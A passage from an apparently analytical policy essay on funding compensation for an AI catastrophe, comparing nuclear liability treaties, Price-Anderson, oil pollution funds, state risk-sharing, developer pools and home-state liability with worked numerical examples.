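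In 1995, Denmark and Sweden proposed a compromise that would give half of the fund to victims in the installation state and half to victims abroad. After ten years, any money left in one half would move to the other. The final version is more generous to foreign victims. They share the first half with victims in the installation state, and the second half is reserved for their remaining claims. At the 1997 conference, Belgium tried and failed to remove every distinction based on where the damage occurs.

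Suppose one of the smaller members in the example has an accident that causes SDR 500 million of damage, nine tenths of it at home and the rest in other member states. The national compensation amount is SDR 300 million and the fund is SDR 117 million. If the court pays all victims at the same rate from the money they share, the result in millions of SDRs is:

| | Damage at home | Damage abroad |
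|---|---|---|
| Claims | 450 | 50 |
| Paid from the national compensation amount | 270 | 30 |
| Paid from the first half of the fund | 52.7 | 5.9 |
| Paid from the reserved half | 0 | 14.1 |
| Unpaid | 127.3 | 0 |

The foreign victims recover everything and the victims at home recover 72%. About SDR 44 million of the reserved half is left over, and official readings of the treaty differ on what happens to it. The U.S. Department of State reads the reserve as giving foreign victims first claim, so the remainder would go to victims at home and raise their recovery to 82%. The IAEA's commentary and an IAEA fact sheet describe this half as exclusively for transboundary damage, in which case the members would never have to pay the remainder.

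The IAEA's reading seems stronger, because the Danish and Swedish proposal had an express rule for transferring unused money and the final text has none. But that reading has an awkward result, since victims near the reactor would receive too little compensation while other governments kept money they had promised.

The reserve gives both countries without reactors and nuclear countries that do not expect to cause a major accident a reason to join. It would matter less for an AI catastrophe like the one described earlier, with losses in thirty states, because almost all of the damage would be transboundary.

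A state can lift the reserve by specifying, before any accident, a national compensation amount of at least SDR 600 million. It must make that money available without discrimination, and the whole international fund is then open to victims at home and abroad. According to *The Compensation Convention*, many countries would have preferred a national minimum well above SDR 300 million, and this rule rewards states that provide more.

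The drawback of setting a higher official amount is that the state can draw on the fund only after that amount has run out. A government may instead keep its official amount at SDR 300 million and provide further national money after the fund, as the United States does under the Price-Anderson Act. Foreign taxpayers then contribute before the rest of the American cover pays out, much as they can under the Brussels rule that opens the third tier at €1.2 billion.

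The choice is more complicated for a state that belongs to both schemes, as Britain now does. Such a state may have to contribute to both funds unless all the Brussels members join the 1997 convention. In 2019 the IAEA's expert group suggested that it could specify €700 million, the Paris Convention's minimum, as its national compensation amount and so lift the reserve. This would not always work, because the reserve is lifted only at SDR 600 million, and the exchange rate between the SDR and the euro varies. At the IAEA's rate for May 2020, SDR 600 million was worth €740 million.

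### From the accident to the payment

As under Brussels, members set no money aside in advance. The British Treasury, for example, has approved the country's share as a contingent liability, a payment due only if a particular event happens. Governments can also decide who ultimately bears the cost, and a US law passes that country's contribution on to nuclear suppliers.

The process of calling for contributions starts when the damage seems likely to exceed the national compensation amount. The state whose courts have jurisdiction asks for the money only when it needs it. If the victims need only a third of the fund, each member pays a third of its contribution. Members must let the money leave the country regardless of their currency controls.

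This convention also sets no fixed deadline for payment. Some negotiators wanted a rule allowing courts to award interim compensation, so that victims would not have to wait for a final judgment. Others thought national law should decide this, and the proposal failed. A country whose law allows interim payments can still call on the fund to cover them.

An earlier draft included an option for states to pay the joint money to other states. In the final text, the state with jurisdiction distributes the money under its own procedures, as in the Brussels scheme, but the other governments may intervene in the proceedings against the operator.

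The treaty is less complete than the Brussels Supplementary Convention on accidents during transport. It lacks the Brussels rule that the country hearing the claims advances the installation state's money and is later repaid, an omission the IAEA's commentary calls difficult to understand. The agency's expert group concluded that the installation state must still make its money available to that country, although the treaty only implies this.

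The 1997 convention lets the installation state pass a law allowing recovery of the public money from an operator that was at fault. The Brussels members gave up this option in 2004. The installation state may be reluctant to pass such a law, because the operator is one of its own companies and much of the money recovered would go to other governments.

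## The case for states sharing the cost of an AI catastrophe

Under an AI treaty modelled on the nuclear supplements, the developer and its insurers would pay first, the home state second and all the contracting parties last, through a joint tier. In the earlier example, the developer and its insurers can pay $20 billion of a $100 billion loss, so the home state and the joint tier would have to cover the other $80 billion.

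### When one government is not enough

The burden of paying $80 billion depends on the size of the home state's economy. It is about 0.3% of annual output for an economy that produces $25 trillion a year, and 16% for one that produces $500 billion. So the worry that one treasury may be too small applies mainly to a small country with a very successful developer, and much less to the United States and China, which are home to most frontier developers. But even a rich home state might struggle to pay if the catastrophe had also damaged its banks and tax revenue.

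Faure and Skogh (1992) made this argument about reactors in *Compensation for Damages Caused by Nuclear Accidents*. They cited a 1982 American study that estimated the cost of an average reactor accident at more than $21 billion and of a large one at about $695 billion. They thought its estimate of immediate deaths was too high, because most people near a plant could leave in time. Even so, the estimated costs far exceeded the compensation available. French operators were then liable for about $10 million, and the whole Brussels scheme provided at most SDR 300 million. They argued that no insurer would accept the remaining risk, but that states were large enough to share it.

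Many victims of an AI catastrophe would also live in countries without an AI industry. Their governments would have no domestic developer to tax or regulate, and nothing would oblige the developer's home state to help them. Tran adds that private insurance is underdeveloped in many countries, so these victims may have little cover.

One of Tran's precedents is the compensation scheme that the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the vaccine-sharing programme Covax set up during the Covid-19 pandemic. It compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault, and it operated even in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts. It also let manufacturers supply vaccines without first working out their liability in every country. Like nuclear law, the scheme made it easier for victims to claim compensation and made the industry's liability more predictable.

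Countries without an AI industry can still gain a great deal from using AI models. This is a better reason than solidarity alone to ask them to contribute to compensation as well as benefit from it, though some countries without reactors objected to contributing under the 1997 convention.

### A promise made beforehand

Governments would probably pay something after a catastrophe even without a treaty. Faure and Skogh expected this after a nuclear accident, but they thought politics would decide who got the money. A government might help families who had lost their homes and leave banks and large landowners unsure whether they would be compensated. Several countries would also argue about who owed what. Agreeing on shares is easier beforehand, when no government knows whether it will need help.

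Donors sometimes give money after a disaster. The EBRD (2026), a development bank that manages international funds for Chornobyl, reported pledges of €303 million to restore the protective structure over the destroyed reactor, almost the same amount as the Brussels third tier. But the donors were free to give less, or nothing, and the money was for repairs rather than for compensating victims.

Setting up a fund in advance does not solve the problem if the contributions are voluntary. The Cali Fund, which governments agreed on in 2024, asks companies that profit from genetic data derived from nature to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their turnover towards conservation. It was supposed to raise billions, but by October 2026 it had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The international fund for climate damage in developing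 countries has raised more. However, B.T.'s *Historisk fond til klimaerstatninger kan blive tømt næste år* (2026) reported that it has received so many applications that it may run out of money in its first year.

The nuclear contributions are legally required, which should make them more reliable than pledges, though no accident had tested the Brussels scheme by 2005. An AI treaty would also need to make contributions a legal duty, because a voluntary fund would give victims little more assurance than they have now.

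### Sharing a loss of unknown likelihood

Governments could sensibly agree to share the cost of a catastrophe even if insurers cannot price it. Skogh argued that an insurer needs an estimate of how likely a loss is because it has to set its price beforehand, whereas partners who divide losses afterwards do not need one.

Faure and Porrini (2017), in *Göran Skogh on Risk Sharing and Environmental Policy*, retell a story Skogh used to explain risk sharing. Two shipowners send similar ships and cargoes along the same route, and nobody will sell them insurance. Neither knows the chance of a wreck, but each believes that the other faces the same chance, so they agree to split the loss if either ship sinks. Other owners join, with shares set according to the value of their ships. In time the members collect payments in advance, set safety rules and adjust the shares as they learn which of them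 run higher risks.

Suppose two states each face a loss L with probability p, and a loss in one state does not affect the other's chance of a loss. Variance is the usual measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread.

| | Average cost to each state | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Each bears its own loss | pL | p(1 − p)L² |
| They split every loss equally | pL | ½ p(1 − p)L² |

Sharing leaves the average cost unchanged and halves the variance, whatever the value of p. With n equal partners, the variance falls to 1/n of its original level. A government that dislikes large, unpredictable bills therefore gains by joining. (This depends on the losses being independent. If a catastrophe hit all the partners at once, sharing would do much less.)

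The partners can benefit from sharing losses even if they disagree about p, the annual probability of a catastrophe. Suppose one government thinks it is 1% and the other thinks it is 10%. They would struggle to agree on an insurance premium, because the first would consider 10% of the insured sum far too expensive and the second would refuse to provide cover for much less. But if each government thinks its own estimate applies equally to both countries, each can see that splitting the losses would make it better off.

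Sharing gets harder if one partner is plainly riskier than the other. Suppose A's annual chance of a $100 billion loss is 1% and B's is 3%. An equal split raises A's average cost from $1 billion a year to $2 billion and lowers B's from $3 billion to $2 billion. A might still accept if it fears the full loss enough. *The Diversification Theorem Restated* (Skogh and Wu, 2005) showed that partners with unequal risks may both gain from sharing.

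They can also change the shares. If A pays a quarter of every loss and B pays three quarters, their average costs return to $1 billion and $3 billion, and both still face less variance than they would alone. The same shares would work if the true chances were 0.1% and 0.3%. So governments need some idea of how risky they are relative to one another, but they don't need to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. This helps with AI, where experts disagree widely about the likelihood.

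People seem to accept this kind of bargain readily, at least for small sums. Ahmed (2007), in *Decisions under unpredictable losses*, put 80 participants at a Swedish university into groups of four. In each of three rounds, each participant received 80 tokens and lost half of them if they drew a black ball from a bucket of 100. They could bear their own loss, share losses with the group, or buy and sell insurance among themselves.

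In the first round the participants all drew from the same bucket without knowing how many black balls it contained, and 90% chose to share losses equally. In the last round they learned that the group's four buckets contained 70, 50, 30 and 10 black balls, but not who had which, and 85% still chose to share equally. Nobody bought or sold insurance in any round.

The experiment supports the theory but is weak evidence about governments. A black ball cost only 20 Swedish kronor, and the participants could talk freely. They also stayed in the same groups throughout, which Ahmed thought might have made it awkward to stop cooperating. Above all, nobody knew that their own bucket was the safest.

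### Are states similarly exposed to AI?

Risk pools among companies have tended to work when the members thought their risks were alike. Faure and Porrini describe mutual clubs of shipowners that cover oil pollution up to $1.06 billion, or about $3 billion with reinsurance. Two similar pools for offshore drilling cover at most $300 million, and the largest oil companies have shown little interest in them. BP and others complained that the pools distinguished too little between good and bad risks, so that big companies would in effect guarantee smaller ones.

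European nuclear operators had the same difficulty. They formed mutual pools to cover damage to their own plants but, as of 2017, had formed none to cover their liability to other people. Faure and Porrini attribute this to differences in national safety rules, which made the safer operators afraid of paying for the rest.

Whether states are alike depends on which AI risk they are sharing. They are fairly similar as possible victims. Almost every country has payment systems and hospital records that a rogue AI agent could corrupt, and it is hard to predict which countries would suffer most. Richer and more digital economies have more to lose, but they could take larger shares of the cost, as the owners of more valuable ships did.

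States differ greatly as possible sources of a catastrophe. A few countries host nearly all the frontier developers, and every government knows which ones they are. In Ahmed's last round, by contrast, the participants knew that the risks differed but did not know who was the most dangerous. A country with no frontier developer could reasonably complain, as BP did, that it would be guaranteeing someone else's risk.

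Skogh's theory therefore supports a pool of potential victims much better than it supports an equal partnership between states with and without developers. To account for the extra risk it creates, a home state would have to pay for a second tier alone or contribute a larger share of the joint tier, and the Brussels convention requires both.

That convention also suggests that governments care less than companies do about whether the members of a pool face similar risks. Its members have shared the risk of nuclear accidents for decades, although some have many reactors and others have none. Their operators never managed to form a liability pool. Political solidarity probably explains part of this difference. It also helps that the shared amount is only €300 million, so a member that underestimated its neighbours' risk would not lose very much. Governments might examine one another's safety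 records more closely before promising to share $80 billion.

Faure and Skogh suggested starting with western European countries, because their reactors were similar in design and safety and they already had organisations in which to negotiate. Others could join later. A joint tier for AI could begin the same way, among countries with comparable rules for developers. Rivalry between the leading AI powers might then keep the most important home states out.

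### Proposals so far

Faure and Skogh proposed a convention that would go further than the existing treaties. Every nuclear plant owner would guarantee up to $1 billion for an accident at any plant in the member states, so 100 plants would provide up to $100 billion. If an accident in France caused $60 billion of damage in France, Belgium and Germany, owners would pay $600 million per plant, and the owners of Sweden's twelve plants would together owe $7.2 billion. Each government would reinsure the plants in its own country, so the Swedish state would pay most of that.

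Under their plan, the industry would share losses first, and governments would act as reinsurers. *A European Nuclear Accident Pool* (Skogh 2008) later proposed making governments directly liable. A state that permitted a reactor on its territory would be strictly liable for accidents there, and European states would share the losses. Each state could recover some of its costs from its own nuclear industry, and the European Union could make members pay. This version is closer to a joint state tier for AI, but most of the world has no equivalent of the European Union to enforce the agreement.

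Very few people have proposed anything similar for AI. Tran comes closest, drawing four principles from nuclear law and other schemes: strict liability, channelling, collective compensation funds and risk-sharing between states. But Tran sees large political and economic barriers to any binding agreement, so the paper analyses the problem rather than designing a fund.

Some of Tran's worries about the nuclear model apply less widely than Tran implies. For example, Tran fears that minimum amounts like those in the Paris Convention could exclude countries with little capital, but those minimums concern operators and the states that host them. A poor country without reactors can join the Paris Convention without insuring anything, and a poor country without AI developers could be in the same position.

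The exclusions in the nuclear treaties could cause more trouble. The Paris Convention frees the operator from liability for damage due to war or insurrection, although Tran describes it as allowing no exception for armed conflict. Both supplements cover only installations used for peaceful purposes. The AI catastrophes that Tran considers include military systems that start or escalate a conflict, and a treaty that copied the nuclear exclusions would pay nothing for those.

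Most other recent proposals involve only one national government or none. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025), an earlier paper by the same author, proposes a state-backed scheme, modelled on vaccine injury programmes, for people harmed while companies test new technology under a regulator's supervision. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that a national government cover AI losses above several layers of private cover. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) would make AI companies collectively liable, and AI Frontiers recommends catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens.

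The United Nations has discussed a Global Fund for AI, but the fund would not compensate anyone for an AI catastrophe. It would spend an initial $1 billion to $3 billion on skills, computing, data and models for countries that lack them, and it would rely mainly on voluntary contributions, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

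### Would taxpayers be subsidising AI companies?

The obvious objection to a joint tier is that AI companies would keep their profits while taxpayers covered their worst losses. Tran thinks this is harder to justify for AI than for vaccines, which protect everyone, because private companies develop AI mainly for commercial gain. Tran finds few scholars who support full state funding of compensation unless the government is deeply involved, for instance by deploying the system or developing it with a company.

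Nuclear law has faced the same criticism for years. *Perspective on the Pros and Cons of a Pooling-type Approach* (Carroll, 2008) reports the argument that low limits on operators' liability leave the public bearing the risks of nuclear power. Estimates of this subsidy depend heavily on the method. *The external costs of nucleair power*, by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, estimates that the uninsured risk of a nuclear plant costs society several million euros a year on average. The figure can be dozens of times higher if it includes people's aversion to disasters.

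The public already bears the risk of an AI catastrophe. If a developer goes bankrupt with $80 billion of claims unpaid, victims and their governments absorb the loss with or without a treaty. A joint tier of compensation funded by states moves some of that loss from victims to taxpayers. It becomes a new subsidy to the developer mainly if governments also give the developer something else, such as a cap on its liability.

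An AI treaty could promise public money to victims and still hold developers liable for everything they can pay, as German law does with nuclear operators.

It could also set the lower tiers high, as the Brussels convention does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that insurance premiums will be high but affordable for the major frontier AI developers. If that is right, governments have little reason to set a low threshold for using public money. They would also do better not to copy the Brussels rule that can make foreign taxpayers pay while the operator still has cover, unless they need it to protect states with stricter laws.

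After paying, governments could try to recover the money from a developer at fault. An AI treaty could require every home state to have a law allowing this, which the 1997 convention leaves optional. Such a law would be worth having, but it would rarely bring in much, because joint funds are due when losses are too large for the developer to pay, and by then the developer may have nothing left. Claims against a careless supplier or a wealthy parent company would be more useful, but the nuclear conventions protect suppliers from such claims by channelling liability to the operator.

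Fees avoid this problem because governments collect them before anything goes wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that a government can ask for something in return for promising in advance to cover losses, and that the American nuclear scheme has earned modest net revenue. A government that steps in only after a catastrophe has lost the chance to ask for anything in return.

Deciding how much to charge is difficult. If the annual chance of an $80 billion call on public money were 1 in 1,000, the average cost would be $80 million a year, but at 1 in 100 it would be $800 million. Governments can share losses without knowing the probability, but they need some estimate of it to set a fair fee. Without one, they could still choose a total that seemed reasonable and divide it among developers according to their relative risk. That would reduce the subsidy, though nobody could say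 by how much.

### Would pooling reward carelessness?

People who do not bear the full cost of an accident may take less care to avoid one, which economists call moral hazard. A joint tier could weaken the incentive to take care for both developers and the governments that supervise them.

Much of this problem already exists for developers. Suppose that better safety testing would reduce the annual chance of the $100 billion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. That reduction is worth $100 million a year to society, but only $20 million to the company and its insurers, because they can lose at most $20 billion. Faure and Skogh made the same point about nuclear operators, which had a financial reason to prevent small accidents first because they would never pay the full cost of large ones.

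Public money above the $20 billion hardly changes that calculation, since the company would not have paid those losses anyway. A cap below $20 billion would weaken the company's incentive to avoid harm. A joint tier might also make lenders, customers or politicians less worried about a risky developer, but this effect is smaller and less certain.

Pooling could do more harm to governments' incentives. Tran warns of a "race to the bottom" in AI regulation if states cover companies' losses. A company's home state would collect the taxes and other benefits of a fast-growing industry while foreign governments paid for most of the damage.

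How serious this is depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose the home state, A, has to pay 20% of whatever the joint tier covers:

| Who pays the $80 billion | A's bill |
|---|---|
| There is no treaty | Whatever A chooses to pay |
| The joint tier pays everything | $16 billion |
| A pays the first $50 billion and the joint tier pays the rest | $56 billion |
| A pays everything | $80 billion |

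Any joint tier gives A less reason to supervise its developers than making A pay everything would. But A now has no treaty duty to compensate anyone abroad, so even the second arrangement would give it more reason than it has today. The third keeps most of the incentive while limiting how much A has to pay. This is the best argument for putting a large home-state tier below the joint one.

The other members would also have a reason to watch A, because they would help pay for its mistakes. Skogh expected members of a pool to monitor one another for this reason, and to charge riskier members more or refuse to admit them. The nuclear supplements make little use of this, since a government's contribution stays the same when it improves its inspections.

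The 1997 convention instead requires nuclear states that join to belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose members must have a nuclear regulator and submit reports on their plants for other members to review. That treaty has no penalties for a poor report. The requirement therefore gives the other contributors some information and a basis for complaint, but it does not guarantee that a member's reactors are safe.

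For AI, governments would have to write the safety rules as well. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests a national version of the bargain, in which the offer of a liability cap encourages developers to accept safety documentation and certification by a federal body. An international treaty could offer states access to shared funding instead of a cap. To join, a home state might have to license its frontier developers, require independent tests of their models and report serious incidents to the other members.

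Expelling a state that broke these rules would be a poor remedy if it left that state's victims without compensation. It would be better to pay the victims and then make the state repay the other contributors. Neither nuclear supplement provides for this, because both allow recourse only against operators and other private parties. But a negligent home state is likely to have money even when its developer has none, so a claim against the state could recover far more than a claim against the developer.

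## The case for making AI developers pay first

AI developers could also fund the joint tier together, with governments only advancing the money so that victims get it quickly, or guaranteeing it in case a company fails to pay. The main argument for this is fairness, since those who profit from AI would pay for its worst losses. That answers the objection that taxpayers would be subsidising them. American reactor operators and the companies that import oil by sea already share losses this way.

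### How American reactor operators share losses

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that licenses American reactors, gives the current amounts:

- Private insurance pays the first $500 million. The owner of each plant site buys this cover from a pool of insurance companies, for about $1.5 million a year on average.
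- Retrospective premiums pay roughly the next $15 billion. Firms in an industry owe such premiums only after one of them has had an accident. The most an owner can owe is about $158 million for each reactor, and there are 95 reactors in the scheme.
- A surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor, applies if a court finds that claims may exceed both amounts.
- Congress then decides whether to provide more.

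Suppose an accident causes $4.3 billion of damage. Private insurance pays $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors pay the other $3.8 billion, at $40 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors pays $400 million, even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant.

Owners can spread their payments over several years, paying at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). At that rate, the $40 million would take two years to arrive and the full $158 million would take seven. This protects the owners' finances, but victims may have to wait for compensation.

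Including the surcharge, the scheme provides up to $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor. The Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the research service cites. The service puts the American limit for a similar accident at $47.8 billion, because the owners would owe premiums for each of the three reactors. The Act does not specify where Congress would find the money for damage above the limit.

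Nobody has yet had to pay a retrospective premium. In the costliest case, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, private insurance covered all of the roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs. The insurers had money ready by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and they advanced living expenses to evacuees. So there is good evidence that the insurance layer works, but no evidence of how readily competitors would pay for one another's accidents.

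Price-Anderson also treats suppliers differently from how the conventions do. The IAEA explains that a supplier can still be liable under American law, but the same pool of money pays on behalf of whoever is liable. The 1997 convention has a clause that let the United States join without changing this. The American approach might suit AI better than channelling does, because the pool would pay for whichever company a court held responsible, so legislators would not have to choose one liable party in advance.

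### Industry money in the drafts of the 1997 convention

The states that negotiated the 1997 convention also considered industry funding. The IAEA lists a pool of operators among the approaches the negotiating committee explored.

Two drafts dominated the early talks. The IAEA's Secretariat wrote what became known as the levy draft, and France and Britain proposed the pool draft. The IAEA's published history leaves out the payment rules of both, including who would have owed how much and when. Judging by their names, the levy draft would have imposed a charge, and the pool draft would have made operators share one another's losses, as American operators do.

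In 1993 the IAEA reported that the two systems were similar in some basic respects. The committee still struggled to find a compromise, and it repeatedly discussed whether to finish revising the Vienna Convention before returning to the shared fund. It then asked the Secretariat for a new draft. The IAEA reported in 1994 that this draft took account of the Brussels convention and both earlier drafts, and that it relied on collective contributions from states. The committee dropped the levy and pool drafts at its eleventh session and later merged the new draft with an American proposal.

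The IAEA gives no reason for the change beyond the difficulty of compromise. State contributions were probably attractive partly because they let each government decide who ultimately pays. A government can pay from public funds if it owns the reactors, or charge the operators if they are private.

### Billing American suppliers

The United States took the second course. Under the convention, it owes its contribution as a state, but the nuclear industry provides the money under a 2007 law, now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. The government assured the Senate in a congressional treaty document that taxpayers would not bear the cost.

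If Price-Anderson covers the accident, which generally means it happened in the United States, the American contribution comes from the Price-Anderson layers. The operators' maximum bill stays the same. Victims gain only what the other members add, which the NRC estimates at up to about $57 million.

If the accident happens abroad and Price-Anderson does not cover it, American nuclear suppliers pay a retrospective premium. Congress reasoned that they should pay because the convention works like insurance, protecting them from potentially unlimited claims over foreign accidents. The duty applies to companies that supply equipment, fuel, services or technology to nuclear installations, or that transport nuclear material, including foreign companies that do business in the United States.

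Suppose the American contribution is $50 million. The Secretary of Energy tells each supplier its share, and the supplier has 60 days to pay the Treasury, which pays the court handling the claims. A supplier that fails to pay may owe interest and a penalty of up to twice its share. Suppliers may instead pay in five equal annual instalments, with interest. If they all did, the first instalments would bring in only $10 million, and the government would have to cover the other $40 million in the meantime. It would also bear the loss if a supplier went bankrupt, because the state owes the debt under the treaty.

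Dividing the $50 million among suppliers has proved much harder. The law bases each share on risk factors that include what the supplier sold and how much, how dangerous a failure would be, and how hazardous and well regulated the foreign plant is. Congress set a deadline of December 2010 for turning these into a formula. The first proposal, the Department of Energy's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Contingent Cost Allocation*, appeared in December 2014. It offered a choice between rating the risk of the particular goods a supplier exported and rating the risk of the part of the nuclear industry that received them.

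Suppliers objected to many aspects of the plan, according to the Department of Energy's *Section 934 Report* (2018). They could not predict what they might owe, doubted the technical basis for the risk ratings and found the record-keeping too burdensome. They also wanted a cap on each company's share, but the department pointed out that capping one company's share would raise the others', because the law makes suppliers cover the whole contribution. Some suppliers thought it might be impossible to write a formula that was simple, predictable and fair.

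The Department of Energy paused its plan to collect data and said it would publish a revised proposal, but its web page for the rule doesn't list one. The latest entry there is the 2018 report. In February 2025 the Congressional Research Service still described the formula as under development. The United States has no settled way to bill its suppliers, nearly 16 years after the deadline.

American suppliers also complain that only they face such a bill. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2015) confirms that the convention's other parties do not charge their own suppliers. A country that charged only its own AI developers would hear the same complaint, which is a reason to write the charge into the treaty.

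### The oil pollution funds

Oil companies pay under a much simpler rule. When a tanker spills oil in a country that belongs to the 1992 Fund Convention, the shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. An international fund then pays more, up to a combined total of SDR 203 million per spill. Its money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year. Each pays the same amount per tonne. Governments report the tonnages but do not normally contribute.

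After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999, the shipowner's insurer paid €12.8 million and the fund paid €116.9 million. If companies in the member states had received, say, 1.5 billion tonnes of oil in the relevant year, the fund's payment would have cost them about 8 cents a tonne. A refiner that received 10 million tonnes would have owed about €780,000.

This rule charges the companies that benefit from the trade, although the shipowner has far more control over whether the ship sinks. It doesn't try to measure risk, but officials can count tonnes at a port, and companies can estimate what a spill will cost them. Governments designing an AI levy would probably do better with a similarly crude measure, such as sales or computing power, than with the risk ratings that have delayed the American rule.

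### Proposals for AI

The proposals to make AI developers pay are national so far. Trout proposed an early one, based on nuclear law, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). The developer of a frontier model would be strictly and exclusively liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Its liability would be capped well above what it could pay by itself, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers take more care, and thought it would just make them scale back their activity.

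Insurance would give developers a reason to care about losses larger than their assets. Trout also suspects that the most successful developers are those that most underestimate the risks. A premium would make them pay for those risks in advance.

Trout expects insurers to pool their money, and suggests that developers could instead form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Either the pool or the mutual could inspect developers and press them to be careful. One precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies regulate themselves. It once got a utility's chief executive fired by telling the company's board and the regulator about warnings the company had ignored. But Trout's plan has no retrospective premium, and it leaves uninsurable losses to the government.

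*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 paper with Trout as lead author, gives the industry a larger role. It recommends considering a mutual in which frontier developers insure one another, because ordinary insurers could not supply most of the money. It also discusses making the rest of the industry cover what a bankrupt developer cannot pay, the idea behind Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability. The paper sketches how these layers might fit together but does not propose what each developer should owe.

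The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, the model bill for American states, has no pool. It applies to harm such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. If several frontier developers helped build the AI model, each is liable for the full loss and can recover part of it from the others. Competitors that did not help build it owe nothing. The bill neither caps a developer's liability nor requires it to buy insurance. In the earlier example, victims would have an unlimited claim against the company in state A, but the company and its insurers would still have only $20 billion.

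### A pool with very few members

Price-Anderson can raise $15 billion from payments of $158 million per reactor because it covers 95 reactors. Five AI developers paying at that rate would raise $790 million. In the example, $80 billion is left to cover, and the developer that caused the catastrophe has already spent everything it had, so the other four would owe $20 billion each.

The largest companies could afford such sums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a projection that technology companies will spend roughly $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, so $80 billion is about a fifth of one year's spending. But a developer without a rich parent company could fail because of a competitor's mistake. The pool might also have fewer than five members, since the same paper reports that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

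Governments could widen the pool by also charging cloud companies, chipmakers and large business users. This would be fair in that they also profit from AI, and it would resemble the American plan to charge nuclear suppliers. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts most of these companies from liability, but a levy would not have to exempt them. However, covering more kinds of company would give governments and companies more to argue about.

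The scheme would also need a rule for small developers. Price-Anderson charges no retrospective premium for reactors below 100 megawatts of electrical capacity. It treats a group of somewhat larger modular reactors at one plant as a single reactor, so six 120-megawatt units would together owe up to $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. Charging every AI developer the same amount would burden newcomers heavily, while charging per model would encourage companies to release fewer, larger models. A charge based on sales would avoid both problems.

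### Paying after a shock to the whole industry

A retrospective premium is worth something only if the other companies are still earning money after the accident. This is uncertain even for nuclear power. By May 2012, fourteen months after the Fukushima accident began, Japan had shut down all its reactors.

AI developers could be in a worse position. After a catastrophe, customers might stop using every company's models, regulators might suspend them and investors might withdraw. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a catastrophic AI failure could cause markets to fall sharply. It estimates that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused an economic slowdown. Developers would then owe compensation when they were least able to raise the money by borrowing or selling shares.

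Collecting the money in advance would avoid this, but it would take a long time. If five developers each paid $1 billion a year, they would need 16 years to build up $80 billion, not counting investment returns. A smaller fund, with bank guarantees for part of the rest, would be more realistic.

Governments could also lend the money and recover it later. Suppose the members of a treaty advance $80 billion to victims and then charge a 2% levy on AI sales in their countries. If those sales are $400 billion a year, the levy raises $8 billion annually and repays the advance in ten years, or in about 13 if the governments borrowed the money at 4% interest. Developers would pay, and so would their customers through higher prices.

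But if the catastrophe halved AI sales, the levy would raise only $4 billion a year, and repayment would take about 41 years at the same interest rate. Governments that had promised only to advance the money would in practice bear much of the loss, and they would need to have agreed beforehand how to divide it.

### Developers outside the treaty

Some developers will be headquartered in countries that have not joined. Those governments would not make them pay, and their courts might refuse to enforce a foreign demand for payment.

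One way to reach foreign developers is to define the duty broadly. The American law on nuclear suppliers applies to foreign companies that are active in the United States, and the Future of Life Institute's bill applies whenever a victim lives in the state or people there could use the model. Such rules make a foreign developer legally liable, but a government can collect only if the company has assets or customers within its reach.

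The oil funds avoid much of this difficulty by charging where the oil arrives. Member states could likewise put a levy on AI services sold in their territory, wherever the developer trained the model. They could make payment a condition of selling there, or collect the money from business customers if the developer refused. If a few large markets joined, the treaty could reach most commercial developers, including those from countries that did not join.

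A developer that sells only in non-member countries would escape the levy, although its model could still cause damage in member countries. A developer that gives its model away for anyone to download would also escape, because it has no sales to charge. The Future of Life Institute's bill holds such a developer liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after the release, but a small laboratory may have few assets to seize. Other developers or governments would then have to pay for the damage, or the victims would bear it themselves.

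## The case for making the developer's home state pay

If a developer cannot cover the loss, its home state could have to pay the rest, because that was the only government able to license, inspect or stop the company. In the example, state A would be responsible for the $80 billion that the company and its insurers cannot pay.

The argument rests on control and benefit. State A can demand tests before a release, send in inspectors and shut the company down, while most of the thirty injured states can do none of this. State A also taxes the company's profits and its employees' salaries, and it gains whatever military and diplomatic advantage comes from having a leading developer.

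Making A pay would also give it more reason to use its powers. Suppose inspections cost $300 million a year and reduce the annual chance of the $80 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. They save an average of $400 million a year, which is more than they cost. But if only a tenth of the losses would fall within A, and A owes nothing abroad, the inspections save A $40 million a year. If A has to pay for all the losses, they save it the full $400 million.

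Nuclear law follows this reasoning up to a fixed amount. The installation state alone pays the second Brussels tier, which is €500 million for a French power plant, and the 1997 convention's cap on contributions does not apply to that state. But neither treaty makes the installation state pay for damage that exceeds the treaty's funds. If an accident in France caused €10 billion of damage, the Brussels scheme would not require anyone to pay the last €8.5 billion.

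The Vienna Convention leaves state responsibility to general international law, so an injured neighbouring state could still claim that the installation state had supervised its reactors badly. The injured state would have to prove this without relying on the convention.

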